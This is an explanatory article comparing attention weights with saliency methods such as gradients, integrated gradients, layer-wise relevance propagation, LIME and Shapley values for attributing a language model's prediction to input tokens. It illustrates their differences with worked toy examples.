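# Saliency methods and attention weights for finding the input tokens behind a language model's prediction

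## What does it mean for an input token to matter?

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. People who build or audit these models often want to know which parts of the input led to a particular output, such as which word made the model classify a film review as negative, or which sentence in a source document led to a false claim in a summary. Researchers commonly use two kinds of score for this. Attention weights are numbers the model already computes while producing its output, so anyone with access to its internals can read them. Saliency methods start from the output and trace or test how much it depends on each part of the input. The two kinds of score often disagree, and since 2019 researchers have argued over which to use and for what purpose.

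### From text to prediction

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give two reasons in *Speech and Language Processing* why whole words would make a poor unit. Some languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Thai, do not put spaces between words. The number of distinct words also keeps growing with the amount of text, a little faster than the square root of its length, so no fixed list would cover them all. Smaller pieces can combine into words that never occurred in the training text.

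A language model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. This vector is the token's embedding, and it had 512 entries in the original transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A stack of layers transforms the embeddings, and the model then multiplies the last vector by a matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, which makes every result positive and the total equal to one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

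A text classifier is a simpler case because it takes a whole text and returns one output, such as the probability that a review is negative, so there is no doubt about which prediction needs explaining. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) contrasts this with a generative model, which makes a prediction at every step and adds each token it produces to the input for the next. A language model can also be used as a classifier. For example, we can give it the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token.

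### Attention, in recurrent networks and in transformers

Most of the 2019 experiments on attention as explanation used classifiers made of a recurrent network with a single attention layer on top, a design that transformers have since largely replaced. A recurrent network processes tokens in order and updates a vector, the hidden state, at each one. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly used a BiLSTM, a bidirectional recurrent network that reads the text from both ends and joins the results. It produces one hidden state hᵢ for each token i, which carries information about the surrounding tokens as well as token i.

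The classifier needs a single vector for the whole text, and the attention layer produces it in three steps. In the form that Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, give for these models, with the letters slightly changed, they are:

- Score: eᵢ = w · tanh(A hᵢ + B q)
- Softmax: αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)
- Weighted sum: h = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

Here w, A and B contain numbers that the model learns in training, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The query vector q represents any input that accompanies the text, such as a question about it. If the input is only a review, q is either another learned vector or is left out of the formula. The αᵢ are the attention weights. A final layer computes the prediction from h.

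If the scores for the three-word review "A dull film" are 0, 2 and 1, their exponentials are about 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The final layer therefore receives the hidden state at "dull" multiplied by 0.67, plus smaller shares of the other two. Ordinary training adjusts all of this to make the predictions accurate, not to make the weights good explanations.

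Transformers apply the same idea many times over. In each attention head, the model multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query q, a key k and a value v. As Jurafsky and Martin write out the computation, the score between position i and an earlier position j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax over all positions j up to and including i gives the weights αᵢⱼ, and the head computes the sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ. A further matrix brings this sum back to the size of the embedding, and the model adds the result to the vector already at position i. The original transformer had eight such heads side by side in each layer, and large language models stack from 12 to 96 layers or more.

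The recurrent classifier has one attention weight per token for the whole text. A transformer with 12 layers of eight heads each has 96 weights for every pair of positions, so anyone who wants a single number per token has to choose among them or combine them. The feedforward layers between the attention layers transform the vector at each position separately and have no attention weights.

### Why the weights look like an explanation

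In recurrent models, attention weights are an appealing measure of how much each token matters. Each token gets one weight, and the weights are never negative and sum to one, so they look like shares of responsibility. They also require no extra computation, because the model already computes them in its forward pass, the ordinary run from input to output. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) traces the common assumption that these weights show importance to the fact that attention layers explicitly weight the representations of the input's parts. If the model multiplies the vector at "dull" by 0.67 and the vector at "A" by 0.09, it seems natural to conclude that "dull" mattered more.

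The results often look right, too. Jain and Wallace show a long film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". Their classifier gave it a score of 0.01, close to the most negative possible, and the attention weights were concentrated on the word "waste". They argue against concluding that this word explains the score, though they admit that the conclusion is tempting. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate attention in transformers with the words "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The weights at "it" are high for "chicken" and "road", the two nouns the pronoun could refer to.

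Saliency methods instead start from the output that needs explaining, such as the logit for "negative". A researcher either computes how that number depends on each token's embedding or changes the tokens and runs the model again. According to Bastings and Filippova, the main advantage of these methods is that they typically take in the whole computation from the embeddings to the output. An attention weight belongs to one point in that computation, where each vector may already contain information from other tokens. Saliency methods require a backward pass through the model or some additional forward passes.

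### Three meanings of "mattered"

If a model classifies the review "A dull film" as negative, the claim that "dull" mattered to the prediction could mean at least three things. It could mean that the score for "negative" would change if the embedding of "dull" were slightly different (sensitivity), that "dull" supplied a large part of that score (contribution), or that the score would drop if "dull" were removed (removal).

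*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The prediction is more sensitive to the second investment, where an extra dollar adds almost ten times as much. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 and the second contributes $10,000. Ranking the investments by sensitivity and by contribution therefore gives opposite orders, and both are correct.

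The same thing can happen in a text. Imagine a toy classifier that reads "A dull film", where each token's embedding is a single number: 0 for "A", 3 for "dull" and 0.1 for "film". Its score for "negative" is the second number times 1 plus the third number times 10, which gives 3 + 1 = 4. A small change to the number for "film" changes the score ten times as much as an equal change to the number for "dull", yet "dull" contributes three quarters of the score. Here, setting a token's number to zero lowers the score by exactly that token's contribution, because the score is a sum and removing one term leaves the others unchanged.

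That agreement ends once the model is not linear. Suppose the toy classifier caps its score at 2. The sum for "A dull film" is well above the cap, so a small change to any token has no effect on the score. Removing "dull" lowers the sum to 1, and the score drops from 2 to 1. Removing "film" lowers the sum to 3, which is still over the cap, so the score stays at 2. One reasonable way to measure contribution is to divide the 2 points in the same 3 to 1 ratio as the tokens' shares of the sum, which gives 1.5 to "dull" and 0.5 to "film".

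| | "dull", no cap | "film", no cap | "dull", capped | "film", capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (change in score per unit of change in the embedding) | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution (share of the score) | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Removal (fall in score without the token) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A hard cap is artificial, but flat regions are common in trained networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such methods, calls this effect gradient saturation. Wherever the model's function is locally flat, a feature can change the prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero. The example also shows why removal results need careful interpretation. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) conclude that a removed token had no influence if the probability is unchanged. That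 conclusion is too strong for "film" in the capped classifier, because "film" would have produced the whole score if "dull" had been missing. Removing both words lowers the score by 2, more than the sum of their separate effects. Ancona and colleagues saw the same dependence in image classifiers, where the effect of covering parts of a picture changed with the size of the patch.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that, at least under its definitions, no method can capture both sensitivity and contribution in one set of scores. The main reason is that a saliency map has one number per input, but even a linear model has one more parameter than it has inputs, its constant term, so the map is too small to summarise the model. A researcher therefore has to choose between measuring sensitivity and measuring contribution. Inconsistent terminology makes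 the choice no easier, because some authors, including Bastings and Filippova, reserve the word "saliency" for contribution as opposed to sensitivity, while others use it for the whole family of methods.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whichever meaning is chosen, a set of scores can look right to a reader and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. A highlight on "dull" is plausible to anyone who knows English, whatever the classifier computed. But if the classifier labels every three-word review as negative, the highlight is unfaithful, and a reader can't tell this by looking at it.

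Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, so they make better decisions. The system is useful even though its choice of which tokens to highlight is arbitrary, so user satisfaction and better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness. In another of their examples, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

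Such cases also occur in real models. Bastings and Filippova cite a 2020 study in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention weight on a chosen set of tokens, even though the models demonstrably still relied on those tokens for their predictions. Someone looking only at the attention weights would have wrongly concluded that these tokens didn't matter.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also point out that highlighting tokens assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The capped classifier violates the independence assumption. Since an explanation is an approximation and will fail on some inputs, they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking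 whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

No agreed measure of that degree exists yet. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem: researchers can assess it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions, and the verdicts can vary across tasks and models. Choosing a proxy also means choosing among the three meanings of "mattered". A test that removes tokens uses the removal meaning, so a method that measures sensitivity may do badly on it without being wrong about the model.

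## How do saliency methods score input tokens?

Every saliency method takes one number that the model computes, such as the logit for "negative", and gives each input token a score. In the formulas below, f is that number, x is the whole input, n is the number of tokens, and xᵢ is the embedding of token i. Some methods differentiate f, while others delete or mask tokens and run the model again. Layer-wise relevance propagation carries the output value back through the network, one layer at a time.

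Two toy functions show most of the differences between the methods. Each has two tokens, and each token's embedding is a single number. The first function is f = 3a + b at a = 0.1 and b = 2, where the output is 2.3. The second is f = min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1, where the sum is 2 but the output is capped at 1. The second function behaves like a classifier given a review that contains both "dull" and "boring", when either word alone would be enough to classify the review as negative.

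### Gradient norm and gradient×input

The gradient ∇ᵢf is a vector with one entry for each entry of token i's embedding. Each entry is the rate at which f changes when that part of the embedding changes. The gradient norm is the length of this vector:

score(i) = ‖∇ᵢf‖

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Jacobian Scopes* that the largest change in f we can produce by moving token i's embedding a tiny distance ε in any direction is ε times the gradient norm. The score therefore measures how sensitive f is to small changes in the embedding. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a token raises or lowers the output.

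Gradient×input takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding:

score(i) = ∇ᵢf · xᵢ

This score estimates how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming f keeps changing at its current rate. It is positive for tokens that raise the output and negative for tokens that lower it.

For f = 3a + b, the gradients are 3 and 1 whatever the values of a and b. When a = 0.1 and b = 2, gradient×input gives 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to a and 1 × 2 = 2 to b. The output is three times as sensitive to a, but b contributes almost seven times as much. Unlike the gradients, the contributions add up to the output, 2.3.

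*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, distinguishes sensitivity from contribution by their units. Sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, and contribution has units of output. Ancona and colleagues add that the two suit different tasks. Sensitivity helps with changing the output, for example by searching for a tiny change to the input that fools the model, while contribution explains an output the model has already produced.

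With real embeddings, the gradient norm and gradient×input can differ even more. If a token's gradient is (3, −4) and its embedding is (4, 3), the gradient norm is 5, but gradient×input is 12 − 12 = 0.

### Saturation and redundancy

For f = min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1, the sum is 2 and the cap is 1, so a small change to either token has no effect and both gradients are 0. The gradient norm and gradient×input therefore give both tokens a score of 0, even though removing both would lower the output from 1 to 0. This is gradient saturation, as in the earlier capped classifier.

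Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-input version of the same function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0. They treat this as a basic fault, arguing that if two inputs differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature should get a non-zero score. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, point out that gradients in language models can also shrink when the model is confident in its output, even at a token that is critical to that output.

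A researcher can avoid gradients altogether by deleting a token and running the model again. This is occlusion, or leave-one-out:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x without token i)

"Without" usually means that a vector of zeros or a mask token replaces the token. In a variant that Bastings and Filippova call omission, the researcher deletes the word from the text. Leave-one-out handles the one-input function correctly, because removing x lowers the output from 1 to 0.

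Leave-one-out fails on min(1, a + b) for a different reason. Without a, the output is still min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so a gets a score of 0, and so does b. The tokens are redundant because each makes up for the absence of the other. Ancona and colleagues show that a token's leave-one-out score equals its value times the average gradient as that token alone grows from zero to its value, with every other token in place. Here b is already 1 while a grows from 0 to 1, so a + b runs from 1 to 2, the output stays at 1, and the average gradient is zero.

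No pair of scores could describe every deletion in this example. Removing a or b alone doesn't lower the output, but removing both lowers it by 1, and two scores of 0 can't add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the scores from five methods, including gradient×input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out, match the effect of deleting every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. Choosing a method therefore partly means choosing which deletions the scores should match. Leave-one-out scores match single deletions by construction, but in Ancona and colleagues' experiments on images and text, the match got worse as they removed more inputs together.

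### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by looking at gradients away from the actual input. The user chooses a baseline x′ that stands for missing information, often a vector of zeros for each token. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

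At α = 0 the input is the baseline, and at α = 1 it is the real text. In between, every embedding is the same fraction of the way from its baseline to its real value.

For min(1, a + b) with a baseline of 0, both tokens equal α at each point on the path, so their sum is 2α. Each token's gradient is 1 until the sum reaches the cap at α = 0.5, and 0 after that, so the average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying this by the token's change from the baseline, which is 1, gives each token a score of 0.5.

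These scores add up to 1, which is exactly the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline. The property is called completeness:

Σᵢ score(i) = f(x) − f(x′)

It holds because each small step along the path changes f by the gradient times the distance moved, summed over all tokens. Adding up these changes gives the total change in f. For the capped classifier in the previous section, integrated gradients gives 1.5 to "dull" and 0.5 to "film", the division that seemed reasonable there.

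A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point, so it uses m evenly spaced ones. With m = 5 in the toy example, α takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so each token gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. The shortfall shows that there are too few steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought it within 5%, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Nguyen and colleagues used only 5 to 20 steps on recent language models to find the few most influential tokens. Fewer steps may be enough to rank tokens, because ranking requires less precision than accurate scores.

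The path from baseline to input does not have to be a straight line. If the path first raises a from 0 to 1 and then raises b, token a gets a score of 1 and b gets 0, and the opposite order reverses the scores. Both paths satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play identical roles and have identical values. For text, however, the points along that line need not correspond to any words. *Week 7*, Bau Lab's course notes on attribution, describes a 2024 variant that bends the path to stay closer to the embeddings of real words.

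Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline, so the scores depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5 for each token, the output of min(1, a + b) is already 1, the same as for the real input, so both scores are 0. Neither baseline is wrong, because each compares the real input with a different reference point. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero. For text, they use zero embeddings because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, although no real text has embeddings that are all zero.

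### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value, called relevance, and divides it among the units of the layer below. It then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the embeddings. A token's score is the sum of the relevance that reaches the entries of its embedding. LRP is designed to conserve relevance, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer.

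In a linear layer, unit j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ hᵢwᵢⱼ + cⱼ, where hᵢ is the value of unit i below it, wᵢⱼ is a weight and cⱼ is a constant called the bias. The standard rule, known as the ε-rule, divides the relevance Rⱼ in proportion to what each unit supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [hᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

The small number ε prevents division by zero. A nonlinear function with one input and one output passes the relevance of its output to its input unchanged. For 3a + b, the rule again gives 0.3 and 2.

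The result for min(1, a + b) depends on how the network computes the function. If one unit adds a and b and the next applies the cap, the cap passes its relevance of 1 to the sum, which splits it so that each token gets 0.5. But the network could also compute the same function as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). Here the ReLU outputs 0, so the whole output of 1 comes from the constant, which receives all the relevance, and both tokens get 0. These zero scores agree with a proof by Ancona and colleagues that the ε-rule is equivalent to gradient×input in networks whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs.

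Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a fault of LRP. They argue that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same scores, since training could have arrived at either one. Their argument is weaker if an explanation should describe how a model reached its output, because two networks can reach the same output by different routes. But the two ways of writing the cap differ too little to justify such different scores.

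LRP had further problems with transformers. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) traces unreliable explanations mainly to attention heads and LayerNorm, the step that rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. Its remedy is to treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. Relevance then flows back only through the value vectors, so a token gets credit for the information that a head copied from it, but none for its effect on where the head attends.

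Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extend the method to that second kind of influence. A head multiplies each attention weight αᵢⱼ by the entries of a value vector vⱼ, and AttnLRP gives half of each product's relevance to the weight and half to the value. If oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ is the head's output at position i, the weight receives

R(αᵢⱼ) = Σₚ [αᵢⱼvⱼₚ / (2oᵢₚ + ε)] · Rᵢₚ,

where p runs over the entries of the vector. This relevance then has to pass through the softmax to the attention scores, and from there to the queries and keys. For one position, with scores sⱼ, weights αⱼ and relevance Rⱼ at each weight, the rule is

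R(sⱼ) = sⱼ · (Rⱼ − αⱼ Σₖ Rₖ).

Suppose two scores are 2 and 0, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose also that the larger weight has a relevance of 1 and the smaller weight has none. The score of 2 then receives a relevance of 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, and the score of 0 receives none. The remaining 0.76 is not passed to either score.

This breaks strict conservation, which Achtibat and colleagues defend because part of softmax's output doesn't come from its input. When all N inputs are zero, softmax still gives each position a weight of 1/N, which acts like a bias. Earlier variants forced all the relevance through the softmax, which can produce extremely large values. On a question about a Wikipedia passage on Mount Everest, two such variants produced relevance scores as large as 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4. For LayerNorm, AttnLRP keeps the earlier remedy of passing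 relevance through the division unchanged.

AttnLRP's scores add up to the logit only approximately. Arras and colleagues note that even in ordinary LRP the sum is exact only when all the model's biases are zero, and programmers can use this to check their code. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that existing LRP methods for transformers also violate conservation because they ignore positional encoding, which represents each token's position.

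LRP used to require special software that replaced the backward pass of every layer. Arras and colleagues show that ordinary gradient×input gives the same scores after small changes to a few layers. To apply the half-and-half rule, the program computes half of each product normally and treats the other half as a constant, which halves the gradient without changing the output. Their version ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies LRP to the graph of operations that standard software records when it computes gradients, with the aim of supporting any model without custom code.

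### LIME and Shapley values

Leave-one-out fails on redundant tokens because it never deletes them together. LIME and Shapley values both use deletions of many different groups.

LIME approximates the model near one text with a simpler function. It masks random groups of tokens, runs the model on each altered text and fits a linear function to the outputs, usually giving more weight to texts close to the original. Each token's score is its coefficient in that function. For min(1, a + b), the output is 0 when both tokens are missing and 1 for the other three possible texts. If all four texts count equally, the best fit gives each token 0.5. If each missing token halves a text's weight, each coefficient falls to one third, because the only text with a different output now counts least. LIME's scores therefore depend on how the user defines "near". They also need not satisfy completeness, and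 the fitted function can be wrong even for the full text. With equal weights, it predicts 1.25 there, while the true output is 1.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Here, the tokens enter an empty text one by one, and each token's score is the average change in output when it enters, taken over all possible orders. If S is a set of tokens without i, and f(S) is the output when only the tokens in S are present, then

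score(i) = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. For min(1, a + b), the first token added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each token comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. Shapley values satisfy completeness because the changes in any one order add up to the full difference.

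| Method | Scores of a and b in 3a + b | Scores of a and b in min(1, a + b) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 3 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient×input | 0.3 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.3 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LRP with the ε-rule | 0.3 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 0, depending on the network |
| LIME | 0.3 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 with equal weights |
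| Shapley values | 0.3 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in this example, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of 0. Along the straight path from the baseline, x₁ is always the smaller number and so limits the output. Integrated gradients therefore gives x₁ the full score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Shapley values give each input 0.5 because both are needed, as the output stays at 0 until both have changed from the baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one method to the other is somewhat subjective.

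Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of tokens, which is more than a million subsets for a text of 20 tokens. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets. A common version, KernelSHAP, is a form of LIME whose weights are set so that the coefficients become Shapley values. Many of the sampled texts are full of gaps and unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output on them may be weak evidence of how it treats normal text.

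Bau Lab also advises caution with LIME and SHAP, the family of methods based on Shapley values, because transformers don't simply add up the separate effects of input tokens. This objection applies most to LIME, which fits an additive function to the model. Shapley values are well defined for any function, but like all single-token scores, they don't show which tokens interact.

### What the user has to choose

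The scores depend on the method and on the user's choices about which output to explain, how to turn a vector into one number and what to use in place of a missing token.

The output being explained can be a logit, a probability or a difference between two outputs. A logit can mislead because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A token that raises every logit by 5 gets a high score for "negative" without making "negative" any more likely. A probability avoids this problem but adds another source of saturation. With two possible outputs, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. That factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The factor is the same for every token in a text, so the ranking by gradient norm doesn't change, but scores from different texts are no longer comparable.

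Explaining the difference between two logits shows why the model preferred one output to another. In their grammar tests, Arras and colleagues explained the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the opposite form, such as singular minus plural. Liu and colleagues also compute gradient norms for the model's confidence and for its whole probability distribution. A later section covers further questions about the output that arise with generated text.

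Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, so gradient-based methods first produce a vector for each token. The vector's length can serve as the token's score, but different measures of length can rank tokens differently. If one token's gradient is (3, −4) and another's is (5.5, 0), the second scores higher by Euclidean length (5.5 to 5), but the first scores higher by the sum of absolute values (7 to 5.5). For integrated gradients, adding up the entries with their signs, rather than taking a length, preserves completeness and shows whether a token raised or lowered the output.

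The choice of baseline affects leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values as well as integrated gradients, since all of them need a replacement for a missing token. For language models, Bau Lab lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and random text as options. Researchers can check how much the choice matters in practice by using the tests described later, in which they know the important tokens in advance.

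### Cost and access

One backward pass gives the gradient for every token, so gradient-based methods don't need more passes to score more tokens. Leave-one-out needs one forward pass for the full text and another for each token removed, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,001 forward passes. For the same text, gradient×input takes one forward and one backward pass, and integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 50 of each. Programs can run many of these passes in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

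| Method | Passes for one output | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient×input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Embeddings and gradients |
| Integrated gradients | m forward, m backward | Embeddings and gradients |
| LRP, AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Every layer, with modified gradients |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 forward | Output scores only |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | 1 forward per sample, often thousands | Output scores only |
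| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ forward | Output scores only |

Deletion methods need less memory than methods that use a backward pass, such as LRP. A backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the program has to store them all, or store some and recompute the rest with a second forward pass. Achtibat and colleagues report that with recomputation, LRP's memory use is proportional to the square root of the number of layers, while deletion needs no such storage. On a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors, they found that deletion methods could handle the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 with a full input of 4,096 tokens, but LRP needed more memory than the machine had. They left KernelSHAP, a deletion method, out of their tests on large language models because it took too much computing time.

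A user's access to the model can limit the choice of method, regardless of how much compute they have. Many companies let users send text to a model and read its output but don't release its weights. Users then can't compute gradients or run LRP, so only deletion and sampling methods remain. They also can't set an embedding to zero, so they have to delete words or replace them with other text. These methods also need the probability of the output being explained. If the service returns only text, the user has to estimate that probability, for example by sending the same input many times and counting how often the output comes back.

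## What does an attention weight measure?

An attention weight measures how much of one position's value vector enters a weighted sum at one step inside the model. How the weight relates to a token's importance depends on what the value vector contains and on what the rest of the model does with the sum. For a model with one attention head followed only by a linear output layer, an exact formula relates the weight to the token's importance.

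### The one-layer case

Let vᵢ be the value vector of token i, and let the output layer take the dot product of the head's result with a fixed vector w. The output is then

y = Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ, with uᵢ = w · vᵢ.

The effect of token i, uᵢ, is the output the model would give if that token had all the attention. The token's contribution is its attention weight times its effect, αᵢuᵢ.

Suppose such a classifier reads the review "Dull film", and y is its logit for "negative". "Film" has a weight of 0.8 and an effect of 0.1, while "dull" has a weight of 0.2 and an effect of 2.0. Multiplying weight by effect gives a contribution of 0.08 for "film" and 0.40 for "dull", so y = 0.48. "Dull" supplies five sixths of the output even though "film" gets four times as much attention.

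If the effect of a token rises slightly and the weights stay the same, y rises by αᵢ times that amount. The weight is therefore a kind of sensitivity. In the earlier investment example, the weight corresponds to the return on each dollar and the effect to the number of dollars invested.

A change to a token's embedding xᵢ can also change the weights. With the query held fixed, the embedding influences y by two routes. The route through the value vector adds αᵢ∇uᵢ to the gradient. The other route runs through the key to the attention score sᵢ, and from there to every weight, because the weights must sum to one. When sᵢ rises slightly, αᵢ grows at the rate αᵢ(1 − αᵢ), and each other weight αⱼ shrinks at the rate αᵢαⱼ. The output therefore changes at the rate

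∂y/∂sᵢ = αᵢ(1 − αᵢ)uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ αᵢαⱼuⱼ = αᵢ(uᵢ − y).

Adding the two routes gives the full gradient:

∇ᵢy = αᵢ [∇uᵢ + (uᵢ − y)∇sᵢ].

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) prove in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* that, with several heads, the gradient is the average of this expression over the heads.

For "film", the rate ∂y/∂sᵢ is 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.48) = −0.304, so raising the attention score of the most attended word lowers the output. If the score rises by 1, the weight of "film" goes from 0.8 to 0.92 and y falls from 0.48 to 0.26, because "dull" loses the weight that "film" gains. For "dull", the rate is +0.304.

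Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, apply the same formula to the training loss and find that gradient descent raises the attention score of tokens whose value vectors reduce the loss by more than the weighted average. This gives attention some connection to usefulness. But the adjustment is proportional to αᵢ, so the score of a useful token with almost no attention barely changes. Training also changes the value vectors, so it can increase a token's contribution without changing its weight.

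### When the weight is a good proxy

In this model, ∇uᵢ and ∇sᵢ are the same for every token, because fixed matrices turn embeddings into values and keys. The factor in square brackets therefore differs between tokens only through uᵢ. If the effects are about equal, the gradient norms and the contributions are both roughly proportional to the attention weights, so attention ranks the tokens correctly by either measure. If the effects differ as much as they do in "Dull film", the most attended token can contribute the least.

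If every token has exactly the same effect, the weights match the contributions perfectly, but y equals that effect whatever the weights are, so changing the weights would not change the model's output. The next section describes experiments in which Jain and Wallace found that very different weights could often yield equivalent predictions.

Different weights can give the same output even when the tokens' effects differ. If three tokens have effects of 0, 1 and 2, the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 1, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) proves a general version of this for a head's whole output vector. Each entry of that vector puts one condition on the weights, and the weights must also sum to one. The transformer BERT has value vectors of 64 entries, so there are 65 conditions, and with 66 or more tokens infinitely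 many sets of weights give the same output.

The model computed only one of these sets of weights, and a researcher can read it off. But if weight can move from one token to another without changing the output, the size of a token's weight can't show how much the output depends on that token.

Attention weights are also never negative, so they don't distinguish words that raise the output from words that lower it. If a word has a negative effect, more attention to it lowers the output further. Lopardo and colleagues show a review in which every method they tried gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient×input marked it as counting against a positive verdict. The attention weights ranked "popular" first. If w · vᵢ = 0, the token's value adds nothing to the output, however large its attention weight.

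Gradient×input combines the two routes. With no bias terms, it equals

αᵢ[uᵢ + (uᵢ − y)sᵢ].

The first part is the contribution αᵢuᵢ, and the second reflects how the token affects the attention weights. If the attention scores in "Dull film" are 1.39 for "film" and 0 for "dull", gradient×input gives −0.34 to "film" and 0.40 to "dull". The value for "film" is negative because shrinking its embedding would shift attention to "dull". Treating the attention weights as constants, as one of the LRP variants in the previous section does, leaves only the contributions.

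### What happens when a token is removed

If we compare words by removing them, which one matters more depends on what happens to the other weights. If we delete a token's term from the sum and leave the other weights alone, y falls by that token's contribution. If we delete the word from the text, softmax runs again over the remaining tokens, and their weights grow so that they still sum to one. Deleting "film" this way gives "dull" all the attention and raises y from 0.48 to 2.0, while deleting "dull" lowers y to 0.1.

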